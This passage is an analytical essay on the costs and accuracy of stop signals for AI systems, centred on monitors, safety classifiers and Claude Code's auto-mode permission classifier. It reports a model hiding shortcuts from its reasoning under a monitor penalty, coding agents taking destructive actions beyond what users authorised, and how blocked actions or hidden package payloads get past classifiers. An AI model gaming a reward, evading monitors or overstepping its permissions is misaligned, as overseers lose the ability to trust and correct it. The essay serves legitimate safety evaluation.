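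The case for always accepting stops is stronger for machines whose judgement nobody can yet check well. Accepting every stop gives up a limited and visible amount of value, because each false stop loses K and the owner can count them. The errors it guards against are harder to see and may be much larger. A machine that halts can still report that it thinks the stop is a mistake and explain why, and the owner can use those reports to find an unreliable operator or a badly set threshold. Conditional deference makes more sense where a false stop can do serious harm and the machine has a long record of being right when it disagreed.

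### Training against a monitor

A machine can also become harder to stop without considering whether to obey. Training adjusts an AI model towards behaviour that scores well. If an alarm lowers the score, training favours anything that sets off fewer alarms, which includes both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the monitor misses.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measured this effect in a small training run that wasn't used for any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent there, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

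A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could therefore have caught at most 89% of them at the start of training and 64% at the end. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

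In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the suspicious words stayed about as frequent throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The size of the effect may differ in other models. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

Penalising actions instead of reasoning doesn't remove the risk, because an action monitor also misses some actions. Suppose a model takes 100 dangerous actions, and its monitor catches 95% of one kind and 20% of another. Training then removes nine-tenths of the first kind, and the result depends on what the model does instead.

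| | Easily caught | Rarely caught | Hit rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| After, with harmless actions instead | 8 | 20 | 41% | 16 |
| After, with rarely caught dangers instead | 8 | 92 | 26% | 74 |

In the second row, the training worked, cutting dangerous actions from 100 to 28. In the third, it made the model far more dangerous in practice. The number of dangers caught falls by at least two-thirds in both rows, so the owner can't tell from the drop in alarms which has happened. A second monitor not used in training might reveal the difference, if it catches the dangers the first one misses. In both cases the old hit rate, H, of 80% is wrong for the new model, and the owner has to measure it again before using it in the break-even rule.

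## Making a weak signal worth having

An owner can sometimes make a signal that falls short of the break-even point worth having without improving the detector. With 1 dangerous action in 1,000 and B = 100K, the weak monitor from earlier (H = 0.5, F = 0.2) loses 14,980K per 100,000 actions. Changing what happens after an alarm, or which actions the monitor checks, can turn that loss into a gain.

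### Cheaper responses and new thresholds

Often the easiest change is to make each false stop less harmful. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its Claude Fable 5 model. Classifiers check each request, and if one flags a subject such as hacking or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead. A user whose harmless question is flagged gets a weaker answer rather than none.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the weaker model took over. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, switching models lowered the pass rate by 5.2 points, while refusing would have lowered it by 22.8, so K was about three-quarters smaller.

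Cutting K by three-quarters is just enough for the weak monitor to break even. The gentler robot response described earlier reduced losses in the same way. But B may also shrink if the weaker model still gives a dangerous user some help. One false stop can also affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

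Moving the threshold requires no extra resources, but on its own it does little to improve a detector this weak. The next table shows gains in units of the original K, assuming bell curves.

| Change to the weak monitor | Hits | False stops | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 19,980 | −14,980 |
| False stops cost a quarter as much | 50 | 19,980 | 5 |
| Best threshold | 1 | 80 | 23 |
| Both changes | 25 | 6,570 | 880 |

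At the original K, the best threshold is so high that the monitor catches only 1 danger in 100. Making false stops less harmful makes a lower threshold worthwhile, and doing both gains far more than doing either alone.

Fable 5 also combined a sensitive classifier with a mild response, which was to switch models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, in which the classifier fires on requests that are very likely harmless. At launch, the safeguards switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some of the switches were absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered one. Such a wide margin would be much harder to defend if every false stop ended in a refusal.

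### Adding a second check

A second check can examine only the actions that the first one flags. Suppose the first check has H = 0.95 and F = 0.10, and the second confirms 90% of its true flags and 5% of its false ones. An action stops only if both checks fire, so

H = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

F = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

| | Misses | False stops in 100,000 actions | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 5% | 9,990 | 9.5 |
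| Both checks | 14.5% | about 500 | 171 |

The likelihood ratio rises 18-fold because the second check is 18 times as likely to flag a real danger as a false alarm (0.90/0.05). Misses nearly triple because the second check can only clear actions, so it wrongly clears some real dangers and can't catch any that the first check let through.

When 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first check alone is better than no stop if B is above 105K, and the pair is better than no stop if B is above 5.8K. The pair is better than the first check alone when B is below 999K. Above that, the 9.5 extra dangerous actions that the pair lets through do more harm than the 9,490 false stops it avoids.

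These limits leave out the cost of the second check, which examines about 10,000 of the 100,000 actions. If a person does the check and each review costs half as much as a false stop, the range in which the pair is the best choice shrinks from 5.8K–999K to 65K–468K. With the same second check, the weak monitor would catch 45 dangers with 999 false stops. At B = 100K, it would gain 3,501K before review costs, and would still come out ahead if each of its 20,030 reviews cost less than about 0.17K.

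The 90% and 5% have to be measured on cases that the first check flagged. Harmless actions that trip one check tend to look dangerous, so a second check that wrongly stops 5% of ordinary harmless actions will probably stop more than 5% of these.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a set of written rules, or "constitution". The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

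In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an updated version of that system with three successors. They paid people to try to get past each one, and recorded a serious weakness whenever a single method produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
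|---|---|---|---|
| Previous: separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The third system uses less than a fifth as much compute as the second. Most of that saving came from a newer, more efficient large classifier, which alone cut compute to about a third. Adding a small classifier as a first stage then roughly halved it. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the large one and sent it about 10% of traffic. If checking all traffic with the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 0.33 and the second 0.10, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. The fourth system replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reuses calculations the protected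 model has already made and needs almost no extra compute. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

A first stage that uses little compute doesn't have to be very good. In an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model. The newer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. That is acceptable in a first stage because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges it sent for that check ended in a refusal.

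Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, and that refusals fell 87%, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the previous system, which refused 0.073% in Cunningham and Wei's own table. The final system also needs less computation than the third one but refuses slightly more often.

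The evidence that the new system misses less is weaker than it looks from the last column of the table. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one.

The 0.05% includes all refusals on real traffic, both correct and mistaken, so F can't be much higher. If 1 query in a million were dangerous and the system caught 80% of those, it would make about 620 false stops for each correct one. That ratio is easy to justify for a filter against weapons of mass destruction but impossible to justify for one against bad language.

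### Voting

Detectors can also run side by side and vote. Suppose each one misses 20% of dangers and wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent. Two detectors would then both miss 4% of dangers (0.2 × 0.2) and both stop 0.25% of harmless actions (0.05 × 0.05).

| Stop when | Misses | F | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector fires | 20% | 5% | 16 |
| Either of two fires | 4% | 9.75% | 9.8 |
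| Both of two fire | 36% | 0.25% | 256 |
| At least two of three fire | 10.4% | 0.725% | 124 |

An owner with two of these detectors should stop when either fires if the break-even ratio is below about 3.4, and only when both fire if it is higher. Ignoring running costs, using one detector alone is never the best policy. Two-of-three voting has lower rates of both kinds of error than a single detector, and it is the best rule in the table for any break-even ratio between about 0.7 and 54. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, that range corresponds to a B between roughly 18K and 1,400K.

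Chemical plants and power stations have long used two-of-three voting for their emergency shutdown systems. A shutdown without a real danger, which engineers call a spurious trip, halts production, and the restart can be hazardous, so K is large. If either of two sensors can shut the plant down, a fault in one is enough to cause a spurious trip. If both have to agree, one sensor that fails to signal danger disables the protection. With two-of-three voting, one sensor can fail in either way without causing a spurious trip or blocking a necessary one, and technicians can repair it while the plant runs.

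### When detectors fail together

The figures in the voting table depend on detectors failing independently, which real detectors rarely do. One blocked pipe can cut off three pressure sensors, and a technician who misreads the manual may set all three wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure and often measure it as the share of a detector's failures that affect all the detectors at once.

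Shared causes of failure most reduce the benefit of a second detector when each detector is good on its own. If two sensors each miss 1% of dangers and fail independently, both will miss only 0.01%. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, both will miss about 0.11%, or 11 times as many. Shared faults can also make sensors agree on a false alarm. In the false earthquake warning of December 2025, three of the five misleading seismometers had the same communications fault.

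For weaker detectors, the more likely problem is that some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose half of each detector's misses are dangers that every detector misses, and half of its false stops are harmless actions that trigger every detector.

| Stop when | Misses | F | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two fires | 11.1% | 7.4% | 12 |
| Both of two fire | 28.9% | 2.6% | 28 |
| At least two of three fire | 13.1% | 2.7% | 32 |

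Two-of-three voting still produces fewer misses and fewer false stops than one detector, but its likelihood ratio has fallen from 124 to 32. Adding more detectors of the same kind would help little, since no voting rule can bring misses below 10% or false stops below 2.5%.

A second detector helps more if it works differently from the first. In tests on about 7,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a small external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the small classifier's stopped more attempts than either did alone, while averaging the two external classifiers' scores helped only modestly. Averaging also keeps more information than voting, because a very high score from one detector can outweigh a slightly low score from the other.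 The researchers chose the weights on the same attempts they used for the comparison, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe another addition in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to judge whether the conversation is potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This needs little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

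These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they would be hit rates only if that classifier made no mistakes. They also don't measure what the new detector adds, since a detector that agreed perfectly would add nothing. The better evidence is that, since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

### Graded warnings

An alarm can show how likely the danger is instead of only sounding or staying silent. If the good monitor (H = 0.8, F = 0.01) had a second, higher threshold, then in 100,000 actions it would give 153 red warnings, 53 of them true, and 926 amber ones, 27 of them true. With B = 10K, operators should stop only for red, because that would gain 430K, while stopping for both would lose 199K. With B = 100K, they should stop for both. A graded warning therefore helps only if the colours lead to different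 actions, or if its users have different stakes.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether people use this extra information well. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied between rounds and averaged 50%. Some students saw only that chance, some only a recommendation, some both and some neither. For half of them protection cost 75 tokens, so it made sense to take the risk unless the chance of a loss exceeded 75%. That resembles work with an alarm, where people carry on unless they get a signal to stop.

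| Information | Paid for protection when they should | Took the risk when they should |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 77% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

The plain recommendation worked best when it matched what people would have done anyway. Showing the probability was much better at getting them to change course. This also held when protection cost 25 tokens and buying it was the sensible default. In that case, 94% correctly took the risk when they saw the probability, compared with 68% when they saw only a recommendation.

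Bolton and Katok attribute part of the gap to the cry-wolf effect. They counted a forecast as a false alarm whenever following it turned out to be the wrong choice. They estimate that each earlier false alarm reduced the odds that a student would follow advice to change course by about 5% if the student could see the probability, and by about 9% if not. A 76% chance of loss implies that the loss may not happen, while "take the cost" sounds certain. In a second experiment with 118 students, explaining how the recommendation followed from the probability was no substitute for showing the number.

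The road-salting experiment also found that advice worked better when it was shown with the chance of frost. But Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots did no better with a three-level alert than with an on-off one, perhaps because they could check the traffic display themselves. A third level also gives much less information than a percentage.

Bolton and Katok's students saw exactly correct probabilities and faced frequent losses, two advantages that most alarm users lack. A monitor's score needs checking against real outcomes before anyone presents it as a probability. When dangers are rare, even a correctly calibrated red warning from the good monitor means about a 35% chance of danger, and an amber one about 3%. The experiment can't show how people would respond to a long run of 3% warnings.

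### Narrowing what the signal covers

A monitor makes fewer false stops if it checks fewer harmless actions. Suppose 90 of the 100 dangers are among 10,000 actions of one kind, such as those that change a company's live database. If the weak monitor checks only these, it catches 45 dangers instead of 50, and its false stops fall from 19,980 to 1,982. With the same detector and threshold, it now gains 2,518K at B = 100K. The narrower scope is better unless B exceeds about 3,600K, when catching five more dangers outweighs avoiding about 18,000 false stops. This calculation assumes that F stays at 20%, but F may well rise, because harmless database changes look more like dangerous ones than other harmless actions do.

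Fable 5's biology classifier is a large-scale example. At launch it covered almost all of biology. In August 2026 Anthropic added detailed exclusions for everyday health and educational questions to the rules, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

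If nearly all of the earlier stops were false, cutting stops by 85% while keeping the same hit rate makes the likelihood ratio between six and seven times as high. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests, but gave no miss rate. The likelihood ratio would have risen even if the hit rate had halved, but for a catastrophic harm, the additional misses could still have outweighed the benefit of fewer false stops.

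A stop signal can also be applied to fewer people. Anthropic planned to give a small number of approved researchers access to Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry classifiers. Among people who have passed a check, p should be far lower, which raises the break-even ratio, and K is higher because the classifiers block their everyday work. Vetting then becomes the first stage of the system, and a dangerous person who passes it faces none of these classifiers.

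## A worked case: approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. A mistaken command can do irreversible damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. The agent deleted shared branches (parallel versions of the code) after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

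Users can handle this risk with a human veto, an automatic stop or no stop. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether a risky action may run. In bypass mode, Claude Code asks about almost nothing. Auto mode launched on March 24, 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

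### How auto mode decides

Claude Code can read and search files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project this way, because the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control, software that records every change. The classifier checks most other actions, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

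It works in two stages. A fast stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. The action is blocked only if both stages flag it.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't read the files and web pages the agent has opened, because an attacker may have hidden instructions there (prompt injection). A separate filter scans that content and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without that content, the classifier can't look up facts, such as who owns the job the agent wants to cancel. But when Anthropic included the explanations and file contents, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overeager actions.

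After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. A false stop therefore typically adds one retry, which keeps K small.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published these figures in March 2026. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user allowed.

| | False stops (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data thefts) | H/F on real actions |
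|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 11 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% | 208 |

The reasoning stage confirms about 89% of the fast stage's correct flags and 5% of its false ones, so it behaves much like the second check in the previous section. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

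The 17% miss rate is 9 cases out of 52, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. (No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure is probably an average over several runs.) The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the classifier may find those harder to catch too.

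This interval matters more for the remaining risk than for the break-even point. Across the interval, the likelihood ratio stays between about 175 and 230, but the number of dangerous commands that get through varies threefold.

Anthropic gives no base rate, so the next table tries three, each for 100,000 checked actions.

| Base rate | Dangers stopped | Dangers missed | False stops | Precision | Beats no check if B is above |
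|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% | 0.5K |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% | 4.8K |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 2% | 48K |

Suppose a retry wastes one minute. Even if only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier is worth having when the average accident it prevents would take more than 48 minutes to fix. If every check also adds a one-second delay, the threshold rises to about four hours. Restoring a deleted database could easily take longer.

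For very serious harms, the fast stage might work better alone. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would catch about ten more dangers than both stages together and make about 8,100 more false stops. This is worthwhile if B is above roughly 780K, which equals 13 hours of repairs if a retry takes one minute. Users can get some of the same protection with far fewer interruptions by writing rules that always block particular commands, such as those that delete live data.

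### What people catch

Comparing auto mode with manual mode requires a hit rate for people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

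| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

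Human approval would also add little on top of the classifier. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the hit rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the experiment may make people look more careless than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Anthropic, which ran the study, sells Claude Code and had an interest in the result. It doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few that were unusually hard for people could have lowered the testers' score.

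The experiment gives no human false-stop rate either. Users reject 3% of real prompts, and nearly all real prompts are presumably harmless, so F is probably no more than about 3%. That would give people a likelihood ratio of at least 4.5, though the two rates come from different groups. The next table applies these figures to 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. It assumes that a person takes five seconds to answer a prompt, the classifier takes one second, and a false stop wastes a minute.

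| | No check | Human approval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers stopped | 0 | 14 | 83 |
| False stops | 0 | Up to 3,000 | 400 |
| Hours lost | 0 | Up to 189 | 34 |
| Hours lost per danger stopped | | Up to 14 | 0.4 |

Most of the time lost to human approval is spent answering prompts about harmless actions. The comparison with the classifier favors people, because their hit rate was measured on clearly dangerous commands, while the classifier's was measured on real overeager commands, which are harder to judge.

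These are averages, and someone who reads every command carefully may do much better than the testers. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person, and still recommends human review of important changes to live systems.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared the modes in use by having an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

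These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions get flagged. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, 63 of which ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Flagging could also have been biased the other way, which would make auto mode's real advantage larger than it looks.

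Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or better backups. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes. To remove this problem, Anthropic would need to assign modes at random and count harm across all sessions.

### Approval fatigue and its workarounds

Programmers call the habit of approving commands without reading them "approval fatigue". In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. High acceptance alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands. The planted commands are better evidence, because the right answer to them was always to refuse.

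Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and there are far fewer of them. But users also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the 39% shows that they read plans but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

Many users have found ways to avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic gives these figures:

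- 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, as of June 2026.
- 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing.
- 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

The share with such pre-approval rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. With these workarounds, people review fewer commands. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, bypass mode alone lowers the effective human hit rate from 13.6% to about 10%, and the pre-approval rules lower it further. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, so one set up earlier doesn't let commands skip the classifier.

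*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same pattern from the users' side. It examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information (a few reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

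Users who approve commands automatically may still be watching the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each command to watching the work as a whole, which takes less effort but can't stop a command that does its damage immediately.

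Researchers know little about how users think when they answer an approval prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents.

### When the request is ambiguous

The classifier does much worse when it is unclear what the user has allowed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests were often vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch, and similar items belonging to other people or systems were off limits.

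The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those, or 81%, partly because it doesn't send direct edits to project files to the classifier. The agent made such edits in 51 cases. It wasn't trying to evade the check, and often the command it expected to use wasn't available. In these tests the files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so editing one had the same effect as running a command.

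The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 27 | 64 | 91 |
| Within scope | 22 | 47 | 69 |

It missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions and stopped 31.9% of the permitted ones, so its likelihood ratio was 0.297/0.319, or about 0.93. A block was almost no evidence that an action was out of scope, since 55% of blocked actions were out of scope, compared with 57% of all checked actions. The sample is small, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5. But a signal with a ratio below 1 has no useful window, because either letting every action run or stopping every action would do better, whatever B and K are.

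Auto mode still raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. That is an increase of four tasks out of 128, with only one run of each task, so it may be luck. Even random blocking can prevent some harm when more than half of the actions are out of scope.

Error rates varied by task. When the agent restarted services, the classifier blocked 13 of 40 permitted actions and only 1 of 4 forbidden ones. Ji and colleagues note that the agent often responded to a block by retrying the restarts one at a time, which added to the false stops. On systems in live use, the classifier stopped 35% of permitted actions, compared with 9% elsewhere (counting unchecked edits too). It still missed 75% of forbidden actions on those systems, compared with 88% elsewhere.

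### Why both sets of figures can be right

Anthropic's 0.4% and Ji and colleagues' 31.9% are both false-stop rates, but they were measured on different kinds of harmless actions. Anthropic sampled everyday work, most of which looks nothing like a dangerous action. Ji and colleagues chose permitted actions that closely resemble forbidden ones, such as cancelling the user's own job when a colleague's job has almost the same name. In signal detection terms, the two bell curves are far apart in everyday work and overlap almost completely in the ambiguous tasks.

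Better reasoning might not separate these curves, because the classifier lacks the facts it needs. If a request covers "my stale jobs", the classifier needs to know whose jobs they are. That information is in the command results, which Anthropic removes to protect the classifier from hidden instructions, so the classifier has to guess who owns the jobs.

If the classifier wrongly stops 31.9% of ambiguous harmless actions but only 0.4% of harmless actions overall, ambiguous ones can make up at most about 1.3% of the everyday sample. An owner whose agents mostly write code can therefore expect results closer to Anthropic's. Ji and colleagues' figures may be the better guide for an agent that mostly cleans up shared servers.

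Their test is also limited because it used simulated systems and relied on an AI model to judge each action. That model agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 actions. Anthropic has changed auto mode since April. The classifier now normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and when a command might discard unsaved changes, Claude Code first checks for them and gives the classifier the result. Most edits inside the project still bypass the classifier, except edits to a list of protected files.

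### Repeated blocks

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Occasional false stops should rarely trigger this, because at a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless checked actions to produce 20 of them. Repeated blocks more often mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems and keeps stopping the same legitimate work, or that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't.

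In the second case the limit is valuable, because each attempt is another chance to get through. Suppose the agent tries different versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier has an 83% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. These chances are somewhat lower if the attempts resemble each other.

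A weakness of the fallback is that it passes the most suspicious actions to people, who caught far fewer dangers than the classifier in Anthropic's experiment. People might look more carefully at a rare prompt after several blocks than at the fiftieth routine one, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end a run at the limit if there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. Fewer runs now end because of false stops, but the agent can go on making new attempts.

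### Later tests

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks at Anthropic's request. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it didn't come only from learning the examples. But Anthropic doesn't give the new version's false-stop rate, so we can't tell whether the likelihood ratio went up or down.

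The number of blocks doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one block, and calls this evidence that auto mode works. But if each session had about 26 checked actions, independent false stops at a rate of 0.4% would produce the same figure even if none of the actions were dangerous.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 720 prompt-injection attacks against each of several AI models in auto mode. None succeeded against the three Claude models. But in bypass mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The 720 attacks were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, and by the rule of three, zero successes in 72 independent cases is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%.

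Willison (2026), the programmer quoted earlier, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the results. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. In this attack, a project's instructions tell the agent to install a package that supposedly downloads files for testing but steals the user's data. The command looks ordinary because the harm is inside the package. Willison would rather limit the data and tools that an agent can reach.

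*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of hidden harm with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A check that reads only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart, so its likelihood ratio on these pairs should be close to 1.

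With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval, a difference that could be due to chance. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues ran both the agent and the classifier on other companies' models, so their results concern auto mode's design rather than the version Anthropic runs.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows an AI approver what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and blocked a command in 1% of the safe twins. When they replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper, keeping the same agent and approver model, the rate of harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

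Wu and colleagues tested their own system on tasks they had designed, and none of the tasks included an attacker who knew how the system worked. A malicious tool might run harmlessly in the copy and do its damage later. Restoring files can't bring back data that has left the computer, so Caper blocks network access during the trial run. Still, the results suggest that the approver's mistakes come from missing information rather than a badly placed threshold, since the same approver blocked 62% of the safe twins when it didn't have the report of what changed.

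Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They offered it actions that a task didn't need, from checking a balance to paying a stranger. Auto mode allowed 54% of them, or 30% when weighted by potential harm, and refused 1.3% to 2.5% of the actions the agent was entitled to take. The weighted hit rate of 70% gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 28 to 55, well below Anthropic's 208 but far above Ji and colleagues' 0.93. The agent's task completion rate fell by 3.4 percentage points.

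The four other systems that Sharma and colleagues tested let through only 8% to 13% of the unneeded actions by the same weighting, but refused 5% to 40% of the permitted ones. Auto mode favours uninterrupted work, which suits most programming, but an agent that can send money needs a stricter check.

### Choosing for a particular agent

An owner can apply these results by sorting the agent's work according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether the classifier has the information to detect it.

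| Work | Sensible arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
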